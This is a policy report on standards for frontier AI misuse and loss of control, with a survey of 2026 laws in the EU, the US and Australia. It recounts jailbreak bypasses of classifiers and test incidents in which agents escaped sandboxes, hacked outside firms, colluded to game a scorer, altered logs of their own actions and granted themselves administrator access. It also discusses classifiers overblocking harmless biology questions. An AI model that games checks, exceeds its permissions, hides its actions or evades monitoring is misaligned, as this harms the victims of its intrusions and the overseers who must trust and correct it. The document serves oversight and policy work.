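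Narrower bypasses soon appeared. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an attack. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls on the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could do the same work. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was, which Anthropic called a problem for the whole industry.

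### Requiring a measure or requiring a result

A standard could require developers to run a classifier on all traffic that reaches a dangerous model. An inspector could check this in the system's records, and the rule would have exposed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters on its contractors' traffic. But a weak classifier would also satisfy the rule, and developers might have to keep using classifiers after a better technique appeared.

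A standard could instead specify a required result. For example, a clause might say that expert testers must need at least 100 hours, on average, to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological weapons.

The average time testers need to succeed is hard to measure. Suppose, for simplicity, that they have the same chance of success in every hour. If they succeed once, after seven hours, the true average could plausibly be between 2 and 280 hours (a 95% confidence interval). If they never succeed, they have to keep trying for about three times the required minimum to establish with 95% confidence that the model meets it, so a 100-hour rule would need about 300 hours of failed attempts. On the same assumption, Anthropic's 1,000 hours would support an average of at least 330 hours.

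Real testers differ greatly in skill, and an attacker needs to find only one very skilled person, who may then share the technique. So the clause would also have to specify the testers' expertise, their computing budget for automated attacks and the kinds of request they try. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many developers already give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have. The GPT-5.5 case suggests that testers must also examine the version the company releases.

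A minimum number of hours also treats all universal jailbreaks alike. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. Reviewers score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could obtain it. They can raise the level that results from these scores but not lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond existing tools, the level is 0.

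That last rule is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it is a poor limit on risk. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that found the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. The scale, like any measure of marginal risk, therefore needs a separate limit on absolute risk. A public standard could still use the scale to set deadlines for fixing jailbreaks, provided that someone other than the affected developer assigns the scores.

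Prescribing measures seems best where an inspector can easily check for them, as with filters on all traffic, records of misuse and a channel for reporting jailbreaks. For resistance to expert attack, the standard should require a result, despite the problems of measuring it, because an inspector can tell little about a safeguard's strength from its presence. Companies also find that strength hard to judge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledged in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting cyber thresholds and developing safeguards can be challenging.

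US government guidance leaves most of these choices to developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published a second draft of its guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1, in January 2025 and took comments until March. The draft recommends that developers anticipate misuse, guard against theft of the model, measure the risk and manage it before release. It is voluntary and doesn't set a minimum time that safeguards must withstand attack.

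### Tiered access and its costs

Anthropic offers the same underlying model at two levels of protection. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations in those fields can apply to use Mythos. When Fable's classifiers block a request, a less capable Anthropic model answers it.

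The line between harmful and legitimate requests depends on context as well as content. Anthropic wants Fable's classifiers to block requests for ransomware or for sabotage of a power grid, which would help attackers far more than defenders. It also wants them to block penetration testing, in which specialists attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. This is ordinary security work, but a classifier cannot verify the permission. The classifiers should allow debugging and installing patches. Anthropic also blocks a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests between these groups, so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

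That caution burdened biologists most. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked. A small outside test by seconds0 found that the classifiers blocked between 53% and 100% of harmless academic questions, depending on the subject, and blocked high-school biology more often than virology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* had reported that safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but an average over all users is a poor measure of the burden on a biology teacher.

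Much of this overblocking was avoidable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology blocks by about 85%. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), by November Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests overall than Fable 5.1, with safeguards that Anthropic considered equally robust. If a standard had required the June filter, developers would have had to keep its mistakes. A standard could instead require developers to publish false-alarm rates for each profession, which would discourage them from meeting a safety target by blocking a whole subject.

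Some of the disruption to legitimate work is harder to remove. The August version still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional drug developers could not rely on it. The main remedy for them is vetted access, and Anthropic has since opened a verification programme for life scientists.

Security specialists have a stronger complaint, which is that attackers keep working while defenders apply for access. In June, about 200 organisations had access to the restricted programme through which Anthropic released Mythos 5. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability available to so few "barely moves the needle", and that wide release lets defenders work as fast as attackers. He was praising the release of Fable, which came with safeguards, so his argument supports giving defenders useful tools more than removing safeguards.

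A company can also offer a narrow service instead of the unrestricted model. Anthropic's business customers can use a product called Claude Security to scan code for flaws with Mythos 5.2, without joining the cyber verification programme. This gives a small firm much of the defensive benefit without letting it direct the model at someone else's network.

Vetting tends to favour organisations that can easily prove who they are, and it is difficult to do quickly. When the June export controls barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time and suspended both models for everyone. A standard that relies on tiered access should therefore include published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. Otherwise a hospital laboratory or an independent researcher could lose access to the best tools without learning why.

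### Stolen weights and open weights

Classifiers, identity checks and monitoring run on the developer's computers, so a thief who copies the weights escapes them all. Almost everything else in a misuse standard therefore depends on protecting the weights.

A security clause can define the required protection by the attacker it must withstand. Keeping out a criminal gang is much cheaper than keeping out a foreign intelligence service, so a standard has to specify which attacker it covers. Mathrubhumi reports that OpenAI encrypted saved copies of GPT-6 Astra and isolated the systems that held them. Prescribed measures deserve more weight here, because a company that has suffered no known theft may have been lucky or may not have noticed one. Hired intruders can test the defences, but only along the routes they think of. The clause will also need frequent revision. After the Zero Energy result,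 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to review cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier.

Some developers publish their models' weights on purpose. Outside researchers can then study the model closely, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' data to another company. But open release defeats most safeguards, as theft does. AISI explains that users can cheaply remove trained refusals and switch off monitoring, and that the developer cannot fix copies it does not host.

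Filtering the training data is the main safeguard that still applies once a model's weights are released. In October 2026, AISI found it effective in open protein models, with little damage to their other abilities, but warned that further training might undo it. A rule that open models must withstand 100 hours of expert attack would currently prevent almost any open release of a model with dangerous knowledge. Supporters of open models could fairly call that a de facto ban. It would be more honest to have testers assume that users will remove the safeguards, and to allow release if the remaining abilities are tolerable.

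Even a strict rule of this kind would reach only the developers it covers. In 2026, AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI thinks open models may show abilities comparable to those in the Zero Energy test in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

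Safeguards on closed models give society time to adapt, which UK AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". A few months can be enough to make useful improvements in computer security. The National Cyber Security Centre has told British organisations to patch flaws within hours, remove unnecessary internet access and monitor their networks continuously. Biological defences, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and wider screening of DNA orders, usually take longer to build. That is a reason to set stricter limits for biology and to wait longer before releasing the weights of models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

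## What would a standard against loss of control require?

A standard against loss of control has to deal with a model that does harm nobody asked for, whereas a standard against misuse has to stop a person. The harm may happen inside the developer's own systems and before any customer has used the model. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers during testing. These cases are the best evidence so far of what a standard against loss of control should contain.

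### The incidents of 2026

In July, agents running on two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, carried out most of the attack. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could attack software, so it had switched off some of their usual safeguards. OpenAI (2026) explained that the test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found an unknown flaw and used it to get out.

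The agents also worked together. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 1,200 of them exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and that 700 joined the attack. OpenAI first said the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, later concluded that the agents could already produce answers without properly solving the tasks, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents also altered records of their own actions.

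OpenAI missed several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which the staff on duty traced to the message board. They decided not to stop the test. The main attack began on 8 July, and Hugging Face detected it and shut it down. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the breach. By then, agents had also entered part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool.

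Anthropic's incidents began with a simpler mistake. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the set-up had left them connected. Models broke into real systems in four incidents:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
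- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

The testing company Irregular had built the environments. The same fault let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model hack an outside service, as Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. OpenAI models also attacked another institution's website during an Irregular test. Irregular said that the Meta case did not involve an escape from containment or a sophisticated attack.

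In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent was doing routine research on medical spending when a public body refused it some data. On 19 June, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took non-public files. The government has found no sign that the agent reached personal information. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach by 12 August and first messaged the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI sent that message to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody acted on it until the following afternoon.

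*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes observers who call the Hugging Face attack the first real-world loss of control. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward disagrees that the agent ran amok, saying it did what it was asked to do and cheated. But an agent can escape control without rebelling, and these agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for days while nobody there knew about the attack. Since people contained the damage, the case probably belongs in the mildest of the three grades of loss of control that Stix and colleagues proposed. It was not an isolated event, since METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

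### Seven requirements

An alignment assessment evaluates whether a model is likely to pursue goals, or use methods, that its developer did not intend. The developer should carry it out before using the model internally and again before releasing it. A check just before release would have come too late for all the incidents above.

A secure test environment keeps a model's actions from affecting outsiders. A requirement for such environments has to cover contractors, since Irregular's environments caused problems for three developers, and government testers, since UK AISI has reported an incident in its own testing of Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic, after its first disclosures, halted cyber tests that could reach the internet while it reviewed its systems. Anthropic has since set conditions for partners that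 test unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

Limits on permissions reduce the damage when another protection fails. An agent that researches medical spending needs to read public websites, so its developer cannot disconnect it from the internet. But the developer can withhold passwords and require a person to approve unusual actions. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government cybersecurity agency, gives similar advice to organisations that use agents for cyber defence. Its recommendations include requiring human approval for high-impact actions and giving an agent more autonomy only as confidence in it grows (GovTech Review, *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*).

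Continuous monitoring should catch what the other measures miss. ASD (2026) suggests live monitoring, alerts and logs. Logs alone are too slow. OpenAI found the Australian breach while reviewing billions of past training and test runs, and Anthropic's first search of its records missed an incident from January. OpenAI has since added alerts for unexpected internet use by its models. Its strategy chief told Australian MPs that these alerts had allowed it to warn the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

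A standard should also require monitors to check facts, such as whether a network address is real, without relying on the model's account. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on records of the incidents, the live ones reliably caught the behaviour. One that read the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it relied on the model's claim that the systems were simulated.

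A tested means of shutdown lets people end a run that has gone wrong, but someone must also have the authority and the duty to use it. OpenAI has shown that it can stop a model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in July the company paused an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. But on 27 June, the staff on duty could have stopped the test and chose to let it continue.

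Incident reporting warns victims and helps other developers avoid the same failure. Australia plans to make it compulsory, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has yet to define an "incident" or say how "rapidly" a company must report one. A simple rule would require a report whenever an AI agent accesses a system without its owner's permission, whatever the agent was trying to do. The deadline is harder to set, because if it runs from the day of discovery, a company with poor monitoring gets more time. A reporting duty therefore works properly only if companies also have a duty to monitor.

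Reports from the company responsible may not be enough, and METR wants independent researchers who can run the models and analyse the training data to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a more limited arrangement after the Hugging Face attack. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks and access to records from outside the period of its own incidents.

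The last requirement would limit how far models can help build their successors. A badly aligned model that writes the next model's training code or safety tests might introduce a fault, or weaken the test that would reveal it. A standard could require people to approve such changes and give the model no way to make them alone. This risk is plausible, since on 19 July another OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself an administrator's login.

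The table matches the requirements to the incidents.

| Incident | Requirement | What the developer would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during Irregular's tests | Secure test environment | Confirm that the models could not reach the internet |
| OpenAI's warnings in May and June | Monitoring and shutdown | Stop the test and investigate |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's own cloud | Limits on permissions | Keep secrets and monitoring tools out of the agents' reach |
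| Attack on the Medicare portal | Monitoring and incident reporting | Notice the intrusion in June and tell the government promptly |
| Mythos 5's malicious package | Alignment assessment | Look for reckless behaviour before the cyber test |

### Three sample clauses

An inspector can enforce a clause only if somebody can observe whether the developer has complied. The clause also needs a pass mark, and an outsider has to be able to check the result. The wording and figures below are illustrative. Take a clause on test environments:

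Before a model is tested without its usual safeguards, people who did not build the test environment must try to reach an outside system from within it. If they succeed, the test must not start. During the test, any connection to an outside system must trigger an alarm and suspend the run within one minute.

The clause has a clear pass mark, and network records would show whether the developer complied. An outsider could repeat the first check, then open a harmless network connection to test whether the run stops.

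This clause would probably have prevented the break-ins during Irregular's tests, because an attempt to open an ordinary website would have exposed the fault. Before the Hugging Face attack, the first check might have found nothing, since the agents used a flaw nobody knew about. The alarm would then have been the main protection. It would have to run on separate systems, because agents that can reach a monitoring tool may be able to disable it. The clause would not suit agents that need the internet. Their developers could list approved sites, but the alarm would miss an attack on one of those sites.

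A shutdown clause might read:

> The developer must be able to stop every running copy of a model within 15 minutes. Any staff member on duty may order a stop, and must do so if the cause of a security alert is still unknown after one hour. An independent evaluator must hold an unannounced drill every three months.

An evaluator could check most of this by timing it. But the clause would not have stopped the OpenAI test on 27 June, because the staff did find the cause of the alert, though they misjudged how serious it was. A better version would list events that require a stop whatever the explanation, such as an agent contacting an outside system, using login details that nobody gave it or opening an unapproved channel to other agents. Someone outside the test team would then have to approve a restart. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to stop in late May, about six weeks before the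 main attack.

A successful drill shows only that the developer can stop the copies it knows about, not how a model would behave if it were trying to avoid shutdown. Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done. Mythos 5's package would have stayed on the computers where it had been installed, so the clause should also require the developer to warn the owners of those computers.

Alignment is much harder to put into a clause. The obvious wording is:

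> Developers must not give a model access to tools until they have shown that the model will not act against their intentions in ways that people cannot correct.

This comes closest to what the public wants, but it fails all three tests. Evaluators can observe a model only in the situations they try, the clause has no pass mark, and there is no agreed evaluation for an outsider to repeat. Anthropic found that in a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but nobody has established what rate would be acceptable.

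A narrower clause could require a model to complete 3,000 runs, in scenarios that an independent evaluator chooses, without one seriously harmful unauthorised action. If the runs are independent, passing would give 95% confidence that the true rate of such actions in those scenarios is below about 0.1%. At $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra in the Zero Energy test, the runs would cost a manageable sum of about $500,000.

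A rate of 0.1% may still be too high. Among 1,200 agents, roughly the number on OpenAI's message board, it would mean about one seriously harmful agent on average. One can be enough when agents communicate, as in the Hugging Face attack, where a single agent found a way in and hundreds were using it within hours. Evaluators would therefore have to test groups of agents as well as individual ones. They would also need scenarios that resemble the real situations in which models misbehave, and nobody yet knows how to choose them reliably.

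### The measurement gap

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a US federal law. The law would require companies to evaluate risks including loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan finds no agreed method for evaluating either of these two risks. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop methods later, together with the companies it would measure. Khan objects that a duty to monitor a risk cannot bind anyone until there is a way to measure it. General standards offer little help because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, most AI standards predate frontier models.

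Recursive self-improvement is hard even to define in a way an inspector could use. Counting AI-written code would not be enough, since a thousand routine edits may matter less than one new training method. Until a better measure exists, a standard can at least require records of who proposed, checked and approved each important change to a new model.

Loss of control is harder to measure than misuse because no person supplies the harmful intention, so the evaluator has to predict the model's behaviour as well as its abilities. That behaviour may change with the circumstances. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a great deal of time and a task that might be impossible. The hardest 22% of the test's tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed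 signals about whether it was real, so its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and they increasingly show signs of doing so. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more of these signs. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test may behave badly later. Tests can also overstate the danger, because a model may do something harmful after correctly concluding that nobody can get hurt. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for the real world.

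Evaluators can investigate this by changing what a model sees. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original incident and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. These experiments suggest that the model interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

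A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but evaluators cannot assume it is accurate, so a safety case that rests on what a model says about itself would be weak. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had said they were in a simulation. After the later experiments, it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs. Monitoring may also get more difficult, since UK AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee.

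### Should rules wait for the science?

Supporters of interim rules want wide safety margins now because agents are already causing harm. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Admits Its AI Model Hacked Hugging Face During a Security Test* reports that US Representative Greg Casar responded to the attack by calling for mandatory independent safety tests and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the outside investigators, gives a more urgent reason, calling the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. A more capable group of agents might hide its actions better or do irreversible damage.

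With a wide safety margin, developers would treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as a real warning, give a model fewer permissions than its results seem to justify, and stop a run when the evidence is unclear. This would slow some useful work. OpenAI said the strict controls it introduced after the attack slowed its research.

The case for waiting is that a rule without a valid measurement may produce little except paperwork. Companies would train models to pass whatever test the regulator chose, and a pass could give the public false confidence. Undefined terms cause trouble too. Khan notes that the United States passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure and four years later still has no settled definition of a reportable incident. But Khan wants some rules for developers now, and thinks they can already be required to publish reports about their safety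 practices.

This objection is strong against a mandatory alignment score but much weaker against secure test environments, alarms and shutdown drills, which depend on ordinary computer security. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. If Woodward is right that the agents simply cheated at a task, the case for these precautions is just as good, because a company can prevent a break-in without determining why the model attempted it.

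However, researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Some people would therefore bar any system that its developer cannot show to be controllable. Their best argument is that if a mistake could be irreversible, the company that wants to take the risk should have to show that it can stop the system, rather than outsiders having to prove that it can't.

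Since nobody can yet supply that proof, a strict version of this rule would probably bar every frontier model, including those that help defenders find software flaws. A looser version would require the measurement that is still missing. Either version would also have to apply before release. Khan describes a June 2026 proposal from Anthropic under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests. Controlling only deployment, however, would not have prevented attacks during internal testing.

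For now, a standard should require developers to run powerful agents only in a secure environment, with live monitoring and a tested means of shutdown, because inspectors can already check all three. It should also require developers to assess alignment and publish the results, including the failures. A good result could justify giving a model somewhat more freedom, but it should not allow a developer to remove the other protections while alignment tests remain this unreliable.

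## Which requirements bind developers now?

As of December 2026, two laws in Europe and the United States bind frontier developers because of the catastrophic risks of their models: the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's that apply from 1 January 2027. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. Australia and Britain have announced rules but not passed them.

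Most of the binding rules require large companies to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. None of these statutes sets a maximum level of risk or specifies how a developer must isolate a dangerous test or stop a runaway agent. The table covers the measures that European and American authorities have adopted or signed.

| Measure | Who is covered | What is required | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Date |
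|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Assess and reduce risks, test and protect the model, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report on each model, report incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
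| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement; report incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Private auditor; state emergency agency; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027, framework and audits from 2028 |
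| US Executive Order 14409 | Models that the National Security Agency designates for their cyber abilities | Nothing compulsory; developers may give the government early access | Federal security agencies | None | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Four layers of control and audit | The companies' own auditors and boards | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

### The EU's AI Act

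The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the EU's term for frontier models. These providers have to test each model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

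Officials may now demand technical records, examine how a model works, question a company's staff and order changes, as JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) explains. They can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or withdraw it. The AI Office is adding 38 people for this work, Fortune (2026) reports, and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

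A developer that signs the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice promises to write a safety framework and to send the AI Office a report on each model before release. If the model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer has five days to make a first report.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission offers companies an incentive. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and that the Commission has promised them "increased trust" and will focus on whether they follow the code. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. A company that refuses must still comply with the act and show in some other way that it does.

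During 2026 the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to obtain some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. Its article *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency was testing both models by September. Anthropic had announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April, so Europe's cyber defenders waited about five months for access.

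### California, New York and Illinois

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents to which a model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

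A large developer has to publish a framework that covers ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model internally. The law lets the developer decide what approach to take on each topic. For instance, a company has to describe how it approaches outside testing, and each model report has to state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the text of the law would allow a company to report that they were not involved at all.

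Once a company has published a promise, breaking it is a violation. The company can weaken the promise later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the promises are binding, frameworks are more reliable than they were as voluntary documents, but cautious company lawyers also have a reason to recommend promising less.

The penalty is small for the companies concerned. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $600 million. A developer with revenue below $500 million must still publish basic facts about a new model and report critical incidents, but it doesn't face the penalty, which applies only to large developers. New York and Illinois copied this exemption.

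The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shares most of California's definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that late amendments brought it closer to California's law. The main difference is that New York will have a dedicated office, paid for by the large developers. The office can write rules and add reporting requirements without a new law.

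A large developer will also need a current disclosure statement on file before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The requirement resembles a licence but isn't one, because the act does not make filing depend on the model's safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may require this to happen on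 its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor should catch a company that ignores its own framework, but won't establish whether the framework is any good, because the auditor checks compliance with the act's requirements, and most of those concern having a framework and following it. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and the act entitles state officials only to the redacted report.

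Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard because developers will operate the same models everywhere. That seems right for paperwork and deadlines, though not for the level of safety. A company is unlikely to write three frameworks and will probably plan for the shortest reporting time.

Congress could displace many of these state requirements. California and New York may let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead, and California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Illinois would let developers comply with a federal law in place of its entire act, but only if that law also requires independent audits. No such federal law exists yet.

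### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they offer it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out requiring developers to get a licence or permission to release a model.

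The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

The agencies had 60 days to design the arrangement, and the White House then said it would keep the result secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the tests may need to stay classified but wants the government to publish what triggers a review, how long it can last and how a company can appeal. She points out that export controls have worked similarly for decades. The government publishes how strong an encryption product or how fast a processor must be before the rules apply, but keeps its assessment methods secret.

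Developers are not legally required to take part in reviews, but the government can pressure them in other ways. In June it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a two-week restricted release. A developer that declines a review therefore cannot be sure it will be allowed to release its model on schedule. About 100 organisations had early access to new models by August, and the government had not published how it chose them. De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, which leaves outsiders with less evidence about the effects of the reviews.

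The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is wider in scope and weaker in law. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with Trump on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
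- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The accord's text covers some of what the state laws leave out. It applies during training, names unintended hacking and calls for an outside check of whether the controls work, whereas Illinois's audit checks only compliance. But a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty, and nobody outside the company has a right to see the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

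The accord mentions that laws might follow, and Congress has several draft bills, though none had become law as of late November. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, with the same compute threshold as California. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Other bipartisan bills include tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

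### Australia, Britain and China

Australia has gone furthest among the governments still planning rules. On 10 November 2026 it announced that frontier AI companies operating there would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with revised standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

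The duty to allow evaluation matters most, because California and New York have no equivalent. Piper Alderman notes that the government has not published a draft bill or starting date, or settled which companies the duty covers, what evaluators may see or how large the penalties will be. The government is also considering protection for companies that report their own mistakes. This could lead companies to report more incidents, but if the protection is too broad, a careless company would escape penalties by reporting itself.

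Britain plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is already under way, but the details aren't settled. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said on 12 October that the amendments would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, AI risks to essential services, and reviews of serious AI incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

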